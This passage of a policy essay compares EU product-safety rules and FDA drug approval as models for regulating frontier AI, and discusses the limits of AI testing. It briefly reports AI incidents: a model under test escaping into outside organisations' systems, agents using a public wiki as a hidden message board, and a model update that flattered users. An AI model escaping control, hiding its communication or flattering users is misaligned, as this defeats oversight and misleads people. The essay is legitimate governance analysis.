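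TÜV Rheinland checked the implant's design file and PIP's quality system, meaning its written procedures for making implants to that design. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV never tested a finished implant or inspected PIP's business records. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

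PIP, whose founder was later imprisoned for fraud, had collapsed by then, so some of the women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that if TÜV had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not buying the approved gel.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take every step necessary to find out. The court left it to national law to determine when a body that failed in this duty owed patients compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV had such evidence. French courts reached conflicting decisions, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV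 had been negligent.

The German result is uncomfortable, but it follows from the rules of the time. TÜV had to react to suspicious evidence but had no general duty to look for it. The maker also chose and paid its own assessor, so an assessor known for asking to see invoices might have lost customers.

An outside audit of an AI developer could fail in the same way. An auditor could read the safety framework, interview staff and confirm that a review meeting took place. Those steps check the company's quality system, but they would not show whether the company released the same version of the model that it tested.

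The EU tightened its rules after the scandal. Notified bodies must now visit makers of medical devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples, and they face stricter checks on their competence. But fewer organisations qualified under the stricter rules, so manufacturers had to wait for certificates, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

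### What the AI Act keeps and what it drops

The AI Act applies the product safety method almost in full to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems are subject to essential requirements, harmonised standards and conformity assessment, and they carry a CE mark. For general-purpose models, including frontier models, the Act keeps the broad legal duties but replaces most of the rest.

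| Step | Wooden train | Frontier model under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Broad legal duty | No part that a small child can swallow | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Technical detail | CEN's toy standard | Code of Practice, until a harmonised standard exists |
| Advantage of following it | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| Who checks before release | The maker, or a notified body if the standards leave gaps | The developer; signatories to the Code also need outside evaluators, with exceptions |
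| Mark | CE mark | None |
| Who watches the market | National authorities | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that count as systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

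The Act doesn't specify how to do any of this, so the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead drafting of a Code of Practice. Around 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part, and the Code appeared in July 2025. By the start of August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

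The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expected in its first enquiries that every developer had either signed the Code or was meeting the aims of its three chapters another way.

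### What a signatory does before release

Before a company that has signed the Code releases a new frontier model, its framework must define tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and state which tiers are unacceptable. The company tests the model for its ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, manipulate people and escape control. It then compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something.

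The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or it has searched and found nobody qualified. This goes beyond the AI Act itself, which doesn't require third-party evaluation, as CSIS points out.

If the company judges the risks acceptable, it may release the model. By the release date, it has to give the AI Office a model report that sets out the evidence and explains the decision, but it does not have to wait for a reply. The AI Office can extend the deadline by up to 15 working days if it has received an interim report and accepts that the company is acting in good faith.

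The procedure resembles the one for the toy train, except that it has no equivalent of the 31.7-millimetre cylinder. As under SB 53, the company sets its own limit on acceptable risk. The Code makes that choice harder to hide because the AI Office receives the full reasoning, though the public may get only a summary. An official who thinks the limit is too lax can say so and argue that the company has failed in its legal duty to reduce the risk, but has no agreed number to cite.

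In a November 2026 open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance about test results and the computing power used in training (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They are right that a report is worth much less if the AI Office cannot check it.

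### The AI Office's first four months

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, require access to models, evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks. In the most serious cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a structured dialogue normally comes before such an order, and that the Commission can make any promises the developer offers in that dialogue legally binding. The Commission can also fine developers, including for misleading answers.

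Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes an additional regulation that took effect on 10 August. Among other things, the regulation covers the technical means by which developers must provide access to a model and how the Commission appoints outside experts to examine it. This access is the Act's closest equivalent to a safety inspector buying a product to test it. An ordinary customer account would not be enough, because inspectors, like other careful testers, need a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but developers do not have to wait for it to do so.

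The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they watch for misuse after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

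That informal contact did not give the AI Office enough evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, or about a similar escape in which an Anthropic model under test got into the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the Office still had to send formal requests in the autumn, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Office asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

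*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that, by early December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no order against a model and no fine under these rules.

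Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the attacks. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Article 2 exemption for pre-market research and testing puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report includes the argument that the attacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

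The two articles are consistent if a developer becomes responsible for the risks of developing a model once it puts that model on the market. A model that is never released would then stay outside the Act, however much damage it did. On this reading, the Commission would have a better case if the companies later released the models involved, or if these were versions of models already on sale. It would be simpler to amend Article 2 so that the exemption ends when a model under test can reach the internet.

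Another incident shows how much depends on information from the companies. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Cornelißen cites reporting by The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI complied.

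The AI Office also has few people for the work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank that later co-signed the November letter, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, which held a special meeting on loss of control in October, and on the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. But panel members with university jobs cannot spend weeks testing each new model.

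### When the technical standards arrive late

The product method depends on standards bodies finishing the technical standards before the law takes effect. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Companies faced legal duties such as achieving an "appropriate" level of accuracy from August 2026, with no harmonised standard defining "appropriate".

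In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties until the standards and the bodies that assess compliance were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest. When a duty starts only after a committee finishes its work, the committee controls the timetable. Such committees include engineers from the companies the law regulates, and those companies lose nothing if the work takes another year. The final amendment set fixed dates instead. According to the European Commission, the rules for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

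Standards were missing, and most member states had also not told the Commission which contact point would handle market surveillance. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), which cites a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

The duties for frontier models began on time, largely because they did not depend on CEN. The experts wrote the Code of Practice in about ten months, finishing two months late but before the duties began. If the Act had made those duties wait for a harmonised standard, they might still not apply. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the Code failed.

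Any law that relies on outside bodies for technical detail should have a fallback like this, and it should be automatic. A legislature could order the regulator to publish an interim standard that takes effect on a fixed date unless the standards body has delivered a better one. Companies with engineers on the standards committee would then have a reason to finish the standard by that date.

### Which parts suit frontier models

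Putting a broad duty in the statute and the technical detail in a separate document suits AI well, because tests for models go out of date quickly. For frontier models, the experts who write the detail should work for the regulator or at its invitation, as they did for the Code. A consensus committee that takes three years would publish tests for models that are no longer on sale. The engineers on such a committee also should not decide how much added pandemic risk the public should accept.

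AI models should get a presumption of conformity only once the tests are reliable enough to justify it. Officials can safely assume that a toy train's wheels will stay on if it passes the pull test, but somebody may find a way to get dangerous help from a model a month after it passes this year's biological test. The presumption would then require officials to prove the danger using evidence held mostly by the developer. The AI Act rightly withholds the presumption from signatories of the Code, but would grant it to developers that follow a future harmonised standard, so the Commission should be slow to recognise such a standard.

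Self-certification works for duties that an outsider can easily check, such as publishing a training-data summary or delivering a model report by the day of release. It works poorly for deciding whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable, because the defect is hard to see and experts disagree on the test. Outside assessors can help with that decision if they have the powers that TÜV lacked or did not use. They need to run the model themselves, see raw logs instead of summaries and make unannounced visits, and they should have to tell the regulator when something looks wrong. Few people could do this work, so the shortage of notified bodies for medical devices is a reason to begin with the few largest developers.

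A developer can recall a hosted model but not downloaded weights, so a product law for AI would have to demand more proof of safety before an open release. Even for hosted models, a recall helps only if the first accident is small. Product safety law tolerates considerable error before sale because faulty trains and airbags hurt people a few at a time, and the first injuries give authorities a reason to act before many more people are hurt. A stolen password or a crashed hospital computer might give a similar warning about an AI model, but an engineered virus might not, so most of the checking for that risk has to happen before release.

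## Drug approval as a model

Drug regulation is the best-known system for checking a product before anyone can buy it. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the results of human trials and approved it. An inconclusive trial keeps the drug off the market. Several proposals for AI borrow from this system, which took more than half a century to develop and has drawbacks that economists have tried to measure.

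### From honest labels to proof that a drug works

The first general federal drug law, passed in 1906, mainly required honest labels. A company could sell almost any mixture as long as it did not lie about the contents. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Clark Stanley, who sold a "snake oil" liniment. Government chemists tested it in 1916 and found mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

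In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company's laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI that opens with the case. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not illegal. The FDA had grounds to seize the bottles only because the label was false, since "elixir" meant a product containing alcohol and this one had none.

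Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended its review, which could last at most 180 days.

This system was enough to keep thalidomide off the American market. The sedative was on sale in dozens of countries when the US application reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, in 1960. She thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, while the American licensee made dozens of visits to press for approval. By late 1961, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children. Some American women also took thalidomide because doctors could hand out experimental drugs under very light rules. *Certified Safe* cites a count of 17 abnormal births in the United States.

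The 1962 amendments did much more than close the gap in the rules for experimental drugs. They grew out of Senate hearings on the high prices of new drugs that might not work, though Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that they would have passed without thalidomide. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA gained control over human trials, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the agency didn't object. The agency also reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

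### Vioxx, from the first trials to withdrawal

The painkiller Vioxx, made by the American company Merck, went through the full modern process and still harmed a great many people.

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, which may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. In Phase I, researchers look for a safe dose, usually in 20 to 80 people, most of them healthy. In Phase II, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, which gives a first idea of whether it works. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand randomly assigned patients. The FDA sees the plans in advance and can order changes or stop a trial.

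Merck applied for approval in November 1998, after testing Vioxx on about 5,400 people. At this stage FDA scientists analyse the trial data themselves, inspectors visit factories and clinics, and a committee of outside experts may discuss the drug in public. The agency approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, just under six months after Merck applied, for osteoarthritis, menstrual pain and other short-term pain in adults. Doctors could prescribe it for other conditions if they thought it sensible, but Merck could advertise it only for the uses on the label.

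By then, Merck had begun another trial, of about 8,000 patients, to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. It was, but 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must protect the heart. The results came out in 2000, but Vioxx's label did not mention them until April 2002.

A later trial, designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, compared the drug with a placebo and ruled out Merck's explanation. In that trial, 46 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

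The trials before approval were too small and too short to reveal the heart attack risk. In the placebo trial, Vioxx caused about one extra event for every 140 patients who took it for a year. At that rate, giving it to 2,000 people for three months would cause three or four extra events, too few to notice among patients old enough to have heart attacks anyway. Researchers eventually found the danger by comparing the number of heart attacks in two similar groups of people. A regulator could measure some harms from AI in the same way, such as those from bad medical advice, but not the risk of an engineered pandemic.

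### Why companies produce the evidence

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. A law could have either part alone. It could require tests but let the company sell the product regardless of the results, or require a licence that anyone could get by filling in a form.

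The combination works because access to the market is the reward for producing evidence. Suppose a drug could earn $2 billion and a proper trial would cost $100 million. If the company can sell the drug without a trial, it has little reason to pay for one that might show the drug to be useless. Under approval regulation, it can't earn the $2 billion without the trial. The FDA also wants more certainty than the company does, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. And since most of a drug company's profit comes from its newest products, it will soon apply again and benefits from a reputation for honest data.

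Companies behave differently once they have approval. The FDA often approves a drug while the company still owes it further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments (31%) five years later. Some of the other studies may still have been running, but without finishing its main trial, a company could not have sold the drug at all.

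A regulator could get frontier AI developers to study their models after release by refusing to consider a company's next model until it had delivered the misuse study it promised for the last one. The regulator would have more leverage than the FDA does, because frontier developers release a new model every few months, while a drug company may wait years between applications.

The evidence is also useful to people outside the agency. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the public knows much of what it does about how drugs work because the law required companies to find out, and that doctors and insurers use this knowledge to reject some drugs the FDA has approved. The institute thinks regulators should require proof of an AI product's benefits as well as its safety, because no one can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits.

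It is fair to criticize the FRONTIER Act's benefit test for not saying how anyone should establish the benefits. But the FDA can demand proof of benefit because a drug company names a use, such as osteoarthritis pain, and runs a trial for it. A frontier model has many uses, including contract law, physics homework and bedtime stories. Trials of three or four of these uses would show very little about the model's overall value.

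### What the 1962 law cost

Companies introduced fewer new drugs once they had to prove effectiveness. Peltzman, an economist, found that they introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold before) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, he built a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs each year from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962, and it tracked the ups and downs well. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. The net loss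 was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

The count of drugs is hard to dispute, but the explanation for the decline is weaker. Fifteen yearly observations are a thin basis for an eight-year forecast, and thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more careful even without the new law. Peltzman's best reply is a comparison with Britain. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer from 1966 to 1971. But research was also becoming less productive in Britain, under milder rules, so the American law probably caused a large part of the decline but not all of it. The 5% to 10% figure also leaves out any deaths or injuries that stricter testing prevented, because Peltzman dealt with drug safety in a separate study.

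Development also became slower and more expensive. The Cato Institute estimates that a new drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and that development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* found that innovation also became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which fits the worry that licensing AI would protect the biggest developers. Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, but this decline began before the amendments, so regulation cannot explain all of it.

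Peltzman's result is a better argument against the 1962 law than against approval in general. From 1951 to 1962, when the FDA reviewed drugs only for safety, American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year, and the agency kept thalidomide off the market. An AI law that required approval only for catastrophic risk would be closer to the 1938 system. Regulators would not have to judge how well a model handled contract law, for example, and on this evidence they should leave that to customers.

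### Faster reviews and looming deadlines

By 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a drug. Under a 1992 law, companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it accepted deadlines for 90% of applications. The deadline was six months for a priority drug and 12 months, later cut to 10, for an ordinary one. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

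Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years of life. They call that an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the faster reviews caused every withdrawal and that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a stronger warning. Philipson and Sun later valued the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

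Faster review seems to have done more good than harm on average, but the deadlines themselves did some damage. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month limit existed, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

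They then compared two groups among 337 drugs from the deadline years: those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the rest. The last-minute approvals had 6.92 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 3.27 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind. If companies withdrew 2 in 100 of the other drugs, the first ratio would mean they withdrew about 12 in 100 of the last-minute ones.

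The study was observational, and difficult drugs may take longer to review. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status and the number of existing similar drugs, but they could not control for everything reviewers knew. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so the larger number depends on few cases. FDA officials disputed an earlier version of the finding. Vioxx, approved three days before its deadline, fits the pattern, but it is only one case.

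Reviewers may hurry even without a formal deadline. A Cato Institute brief (2021) estimates that drugs approved in the rush at the end of a month or year cause losses of $1.2 billion to $8 billion annually. It suggests spreading approvals out, or holding some from busy periods for a second look. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that he and his co-authors did not want to abolish deadlines but thought other methods might better balance speed and care.

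An AI regulator would need a deadline more than the FDA does, because a ten-month review could outlast the model's useful life. But the penalty for missing it should be small. The FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it was late too often, which gave it a strong reason to approve a doubtful drug on the last day. A law such as the MONITOR Act could instead let the regulator extend a review by 30 days whenever it published a specific unanswered question. The law would also have to state what happens when time runs out, since under the 1938 law a drug was approved automatically if the reviewer didn't act in time.

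Fees are a sensible way to pay for reviewers, but the AI Now Institute warns that the FDA must regularly submit its budget to the companies that pay the fees, which gives the industry leverage over the agency. Congress could avoid this by fixing the fee in the statute.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell do not think the conditions for an FDA-style regulator of AI exist yet. Drug approval depends on the regulator being able to say what the product is, measure its risks, and see who is developing and testing it. With frontier AI, a regulator can do each of these only partly, if at all.

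Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so an agency can pool the experiences of 10,000 patients to learn what to expect for the next one. Fine-tuning and new tools can turn one AI model into thousands of variants, so a regulator cannot easily pool incident reports. The company that changes the model may also be a customer that lacks both the staff and the inside information to test it again. Unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model could still cause harm if a thief copied and used it, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should begin before training.

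The second difficulty is that nobody knows all the ways a model could do harm. Drugs often damage the liver, for instance, and scientists have spent decades learning to measure how frequently and how badly. With AI, a regulator may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be dangers that no one has imagined, and testers cannot look for those. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which checked how financial companies would cope with a downturn but did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also warn against the opposite mistake of banning a product because somebody has imagined a terrible outcome.

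The FDA often approves a drug on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for what patients care about. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they reasonably believed that irregular heartbeats caused deaths. When researchers ran a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. An uplift trial also uses a surrogate endpoint, because it measures the quality of a plan for a biological weapon rather than the outcome of a real attack. No one will ever run a trial to check whether better plans lead to real attacks.

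Finally, a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, in the countries that allow it, but a virus engineered with a model's help, or the model's own weights, could cross any border. A strict regulator in one country therefore gives limited protection if another country has none, so Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. They are less worried than many people about a race to the bottom, because European drug rules were once laxer than American ones and Europe later tightened them.

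They name two main obstacles: enforcing the rules, and the lack of warning signs for catastrophic risk as established as those doctors have for liver damage. Enforcement looks more manageable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators can notice it, and only a few companies can afford it. Carpenter and Ezell observe that approval may work best in an industry with few producers, and frontier AI largely fits that description. But there are few inspectors. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the European AI Office has a few dozen people evaluating models.

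They would keep the gradual way drug law developed. The FDA had the power to inspect and remove drugs three decades before it could veto them, and its standards improved along with pharmacology and statistics. Registration, reporting duties and incident databases could play the same early role for AI by showing regulators which tests predict trouble. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter wrote that governments could try parts of an approval system without committing to all of it, since AI rules may be easier to reverse than others.

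Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, under this plan, the worst accident may happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it. A legislature could instead begin by requiring approval for a single danger, such as help with biological weapons, and rely on reporting for everything else. Regulators would learn how to run a review while already covering the risk for which learning from accidents is least acceptable.

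### Proposals that borrow from the FDA and from aviation

The AI Now Institute agrees that drug approval is a poor fit for frontier models. It thinks FDA-style review translates best to finished applications, such as a program that reads X-rays, because a company can name the task and show how well the program does it. It would require at least documentation for the underlying models, and it suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for them.

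The FDA already reviews AI medical devices. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) found 1,247 of them on the agency's list in December 2025, about 94% of which had come through a less demanding route called 510(k). Under 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. An all-metal hip implant called the ASR XL reached American patients this way in 2005, and its maker recalled it in 2010 because so many had failed. An AI law that cleared each model for being no worse than the last would also allow small differences to add up over successive models.

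These devices also provide little evidence of how the agency would handle a chatbot. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's device system as the most accountable of the systems it examined, but notes that most of the devices use fixed, narrow algorithms and that the agency had authorised none based on generative AI.

The FDA's practice of approving changes to medical devices in advance is worth copying. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to seek approval for a plan of future changes along with the device itself, and it can then make those changes without a new application. A frontier AI developer could likewise get permission to keep retraining a model as long as its score on a virology test stayed within three points of the reviewed version's score.

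Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop are more willing than the AI Now Institute to apply the drug approval model to frontier systems. *Safe Before Sale* (2023), their paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, starts from the FDA's rules for the riskiest medical devices and proposes approval gates at several points in an AI model's development and use. Developers would have to prove that their models are safe, regulators would get direct access to the models, and industry fees would pay for the work. To deal with uncertain harms, the paper proposes continued testing after release, but this would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

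*Certified Safe* takes aviation as its main model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements for a new type of plane, and on the tests that will show whether it meets them. Under the proposal, an AI developer would need permission before starting a training run above a large computing threshold. Permission would depend on the developer's security and its forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would write the list of requirements and the developer would plan an experiment for each. If the finished model passed, the developer would receive a deployment card listing the model's permitted uses and required safeguards.

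This handles theft and internal use better than a drug-style review just before release, and an agreed list can change with each model. But the two sides must predict abilities that often surprise the people who train the model. *Certified Safe* itself names writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments for them among its main challenges.

It cites the safety record of American airlines as proof that certification works. The Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample. The FAA certified it in 2017 as an update of a design from the 1960s and left much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Late in development, Boeing gave flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down, and important FAA officials did not know. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people. A frontier developer would be in Boeing's position with nearly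 every update, since it would know far more about the change than the regulator and have good commercial reasons to call it minor.

Any American approval scheme would also be challenged in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that licensing frontier models would be constitutional and could be more flexible than older systems. The AI Now Institute lists free speech challenges among its unresolved questions. These challenges would probably be hardest to answer for open weights, because releasing weights resembles publishing.

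### When a review is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows what approval would have to achieve. A review of one model pays for itself if

p × d × H > C + (1 − p) × f × B

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that the review detects the danger, and H is the harm the model would otherwise do. C is the loss caused by the delay, f is the chance that the review wrongly blocks a safe model, and B is the benefit the public then misses.

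Take these figures, which are invented:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the model is dangerous (p) | 2% |
| Chance of detecting the danger (d) | 60% |
| Harm from a dangerous model (H) | $50 billion |
| Cost of delay (C) | $0.2 billion |
| False alarm rate (f) | 5% |
| Benefit lost if a safe model is blocked (B) | $3 billion |

The left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 50, or $0.60 billion of harm avoided. The right side is 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 3, or about $0.35 billion, so the review is worth having. If the review detects only 30% of dangerous models, the left side falls to $0.30 billion and the review costs more than it saves. With these figures, it needs to detect about 35% of them to break even.

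The calculation ignores any benefit lost when the review correctly blocks a dangerous model. If that benefit is also $3 billion, it adds only $36 million to the cost. A bigger omission is that other developers may soon release an equally dangerous model, in which case blocking one avoids much less than $50 billion.

The inequality also leaves out drug approval's main effect, which is to change what companies submit. If developers expect a review and make half of their dangerous models safe beforehand, p falls from 2% to 1%, which avoids $0.50 billion of harm. A review that catches 30% of the remaining dangerous models avoids another $0.15 billion, for a total of $0.65 billion, well above the cost. So a fairly weak test might still be worth requiring, but only if developers respond by making their models safer. If they learn to pass the test instead, p stays at 2% and d falls.

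The result depends just as much on which models the regulator reviews. If a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous, a review that catches 60% of dangerous models avoids $3 million of harm on average but costs about $350 million, more than a hundred times as much. No plausible improvement in testing would make up the difference, so a legislature that wants the benefits of approval to exceed its costs has to reserve it for the few models most likely to be dangerous.

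## What tests can show and who should run them

A review before release is only as reliable as its tests and the people who run them. Tests can often show that a frontier model is dangerous but rarely that it is safe. The people who know the model best have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that wants to sell it.

### What a law needs from a test

A regulator can enforce a test result only if the test measures the harm the law is about, gives much the same result when someone else repeats it, and has a pass mark. The pull test for toy trains meets all three conditions, but no test for catastrophic risk from AI does yet.

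A model can pass its tests and still be faulty. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and praised plainly bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that none of its release tests measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the scores were good. A law requiring good scores on those tests would not have prevented the release.

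Two honest laboratories that test the same model with different questions can easily disagree about whether it is legal. Suppose the law forbids releasing a model that scores above 50% on a 200-question exam about dangerous biology. A model that could answer exactly half of all such questions would usually score between 43% and 57%. Researchers often ignore this kind of error. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 AI benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests when comparing models.

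The score also depends on how much computing power the tester lets the model use. In early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated company networks. Letting them process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their results by up to 59%. A legal test therefore has to specify the computing budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and these should match what a determined attacker could afford. A test with a small computing budget would be cheap to repeat but would miss much of the danger.

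Developers also disagree about where to set the pass mark. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that Meta's framework calls for safeguards only when a model has every ability needed for a threat scenario, while OpenAI or Anthropic may act when it has only some of them. One company could therefore hold back a model that another would release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI's progress in improving itself, or even help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. She was reviewing an OpenAI proposal for CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it is supposed to evaluate.

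### Capability tests

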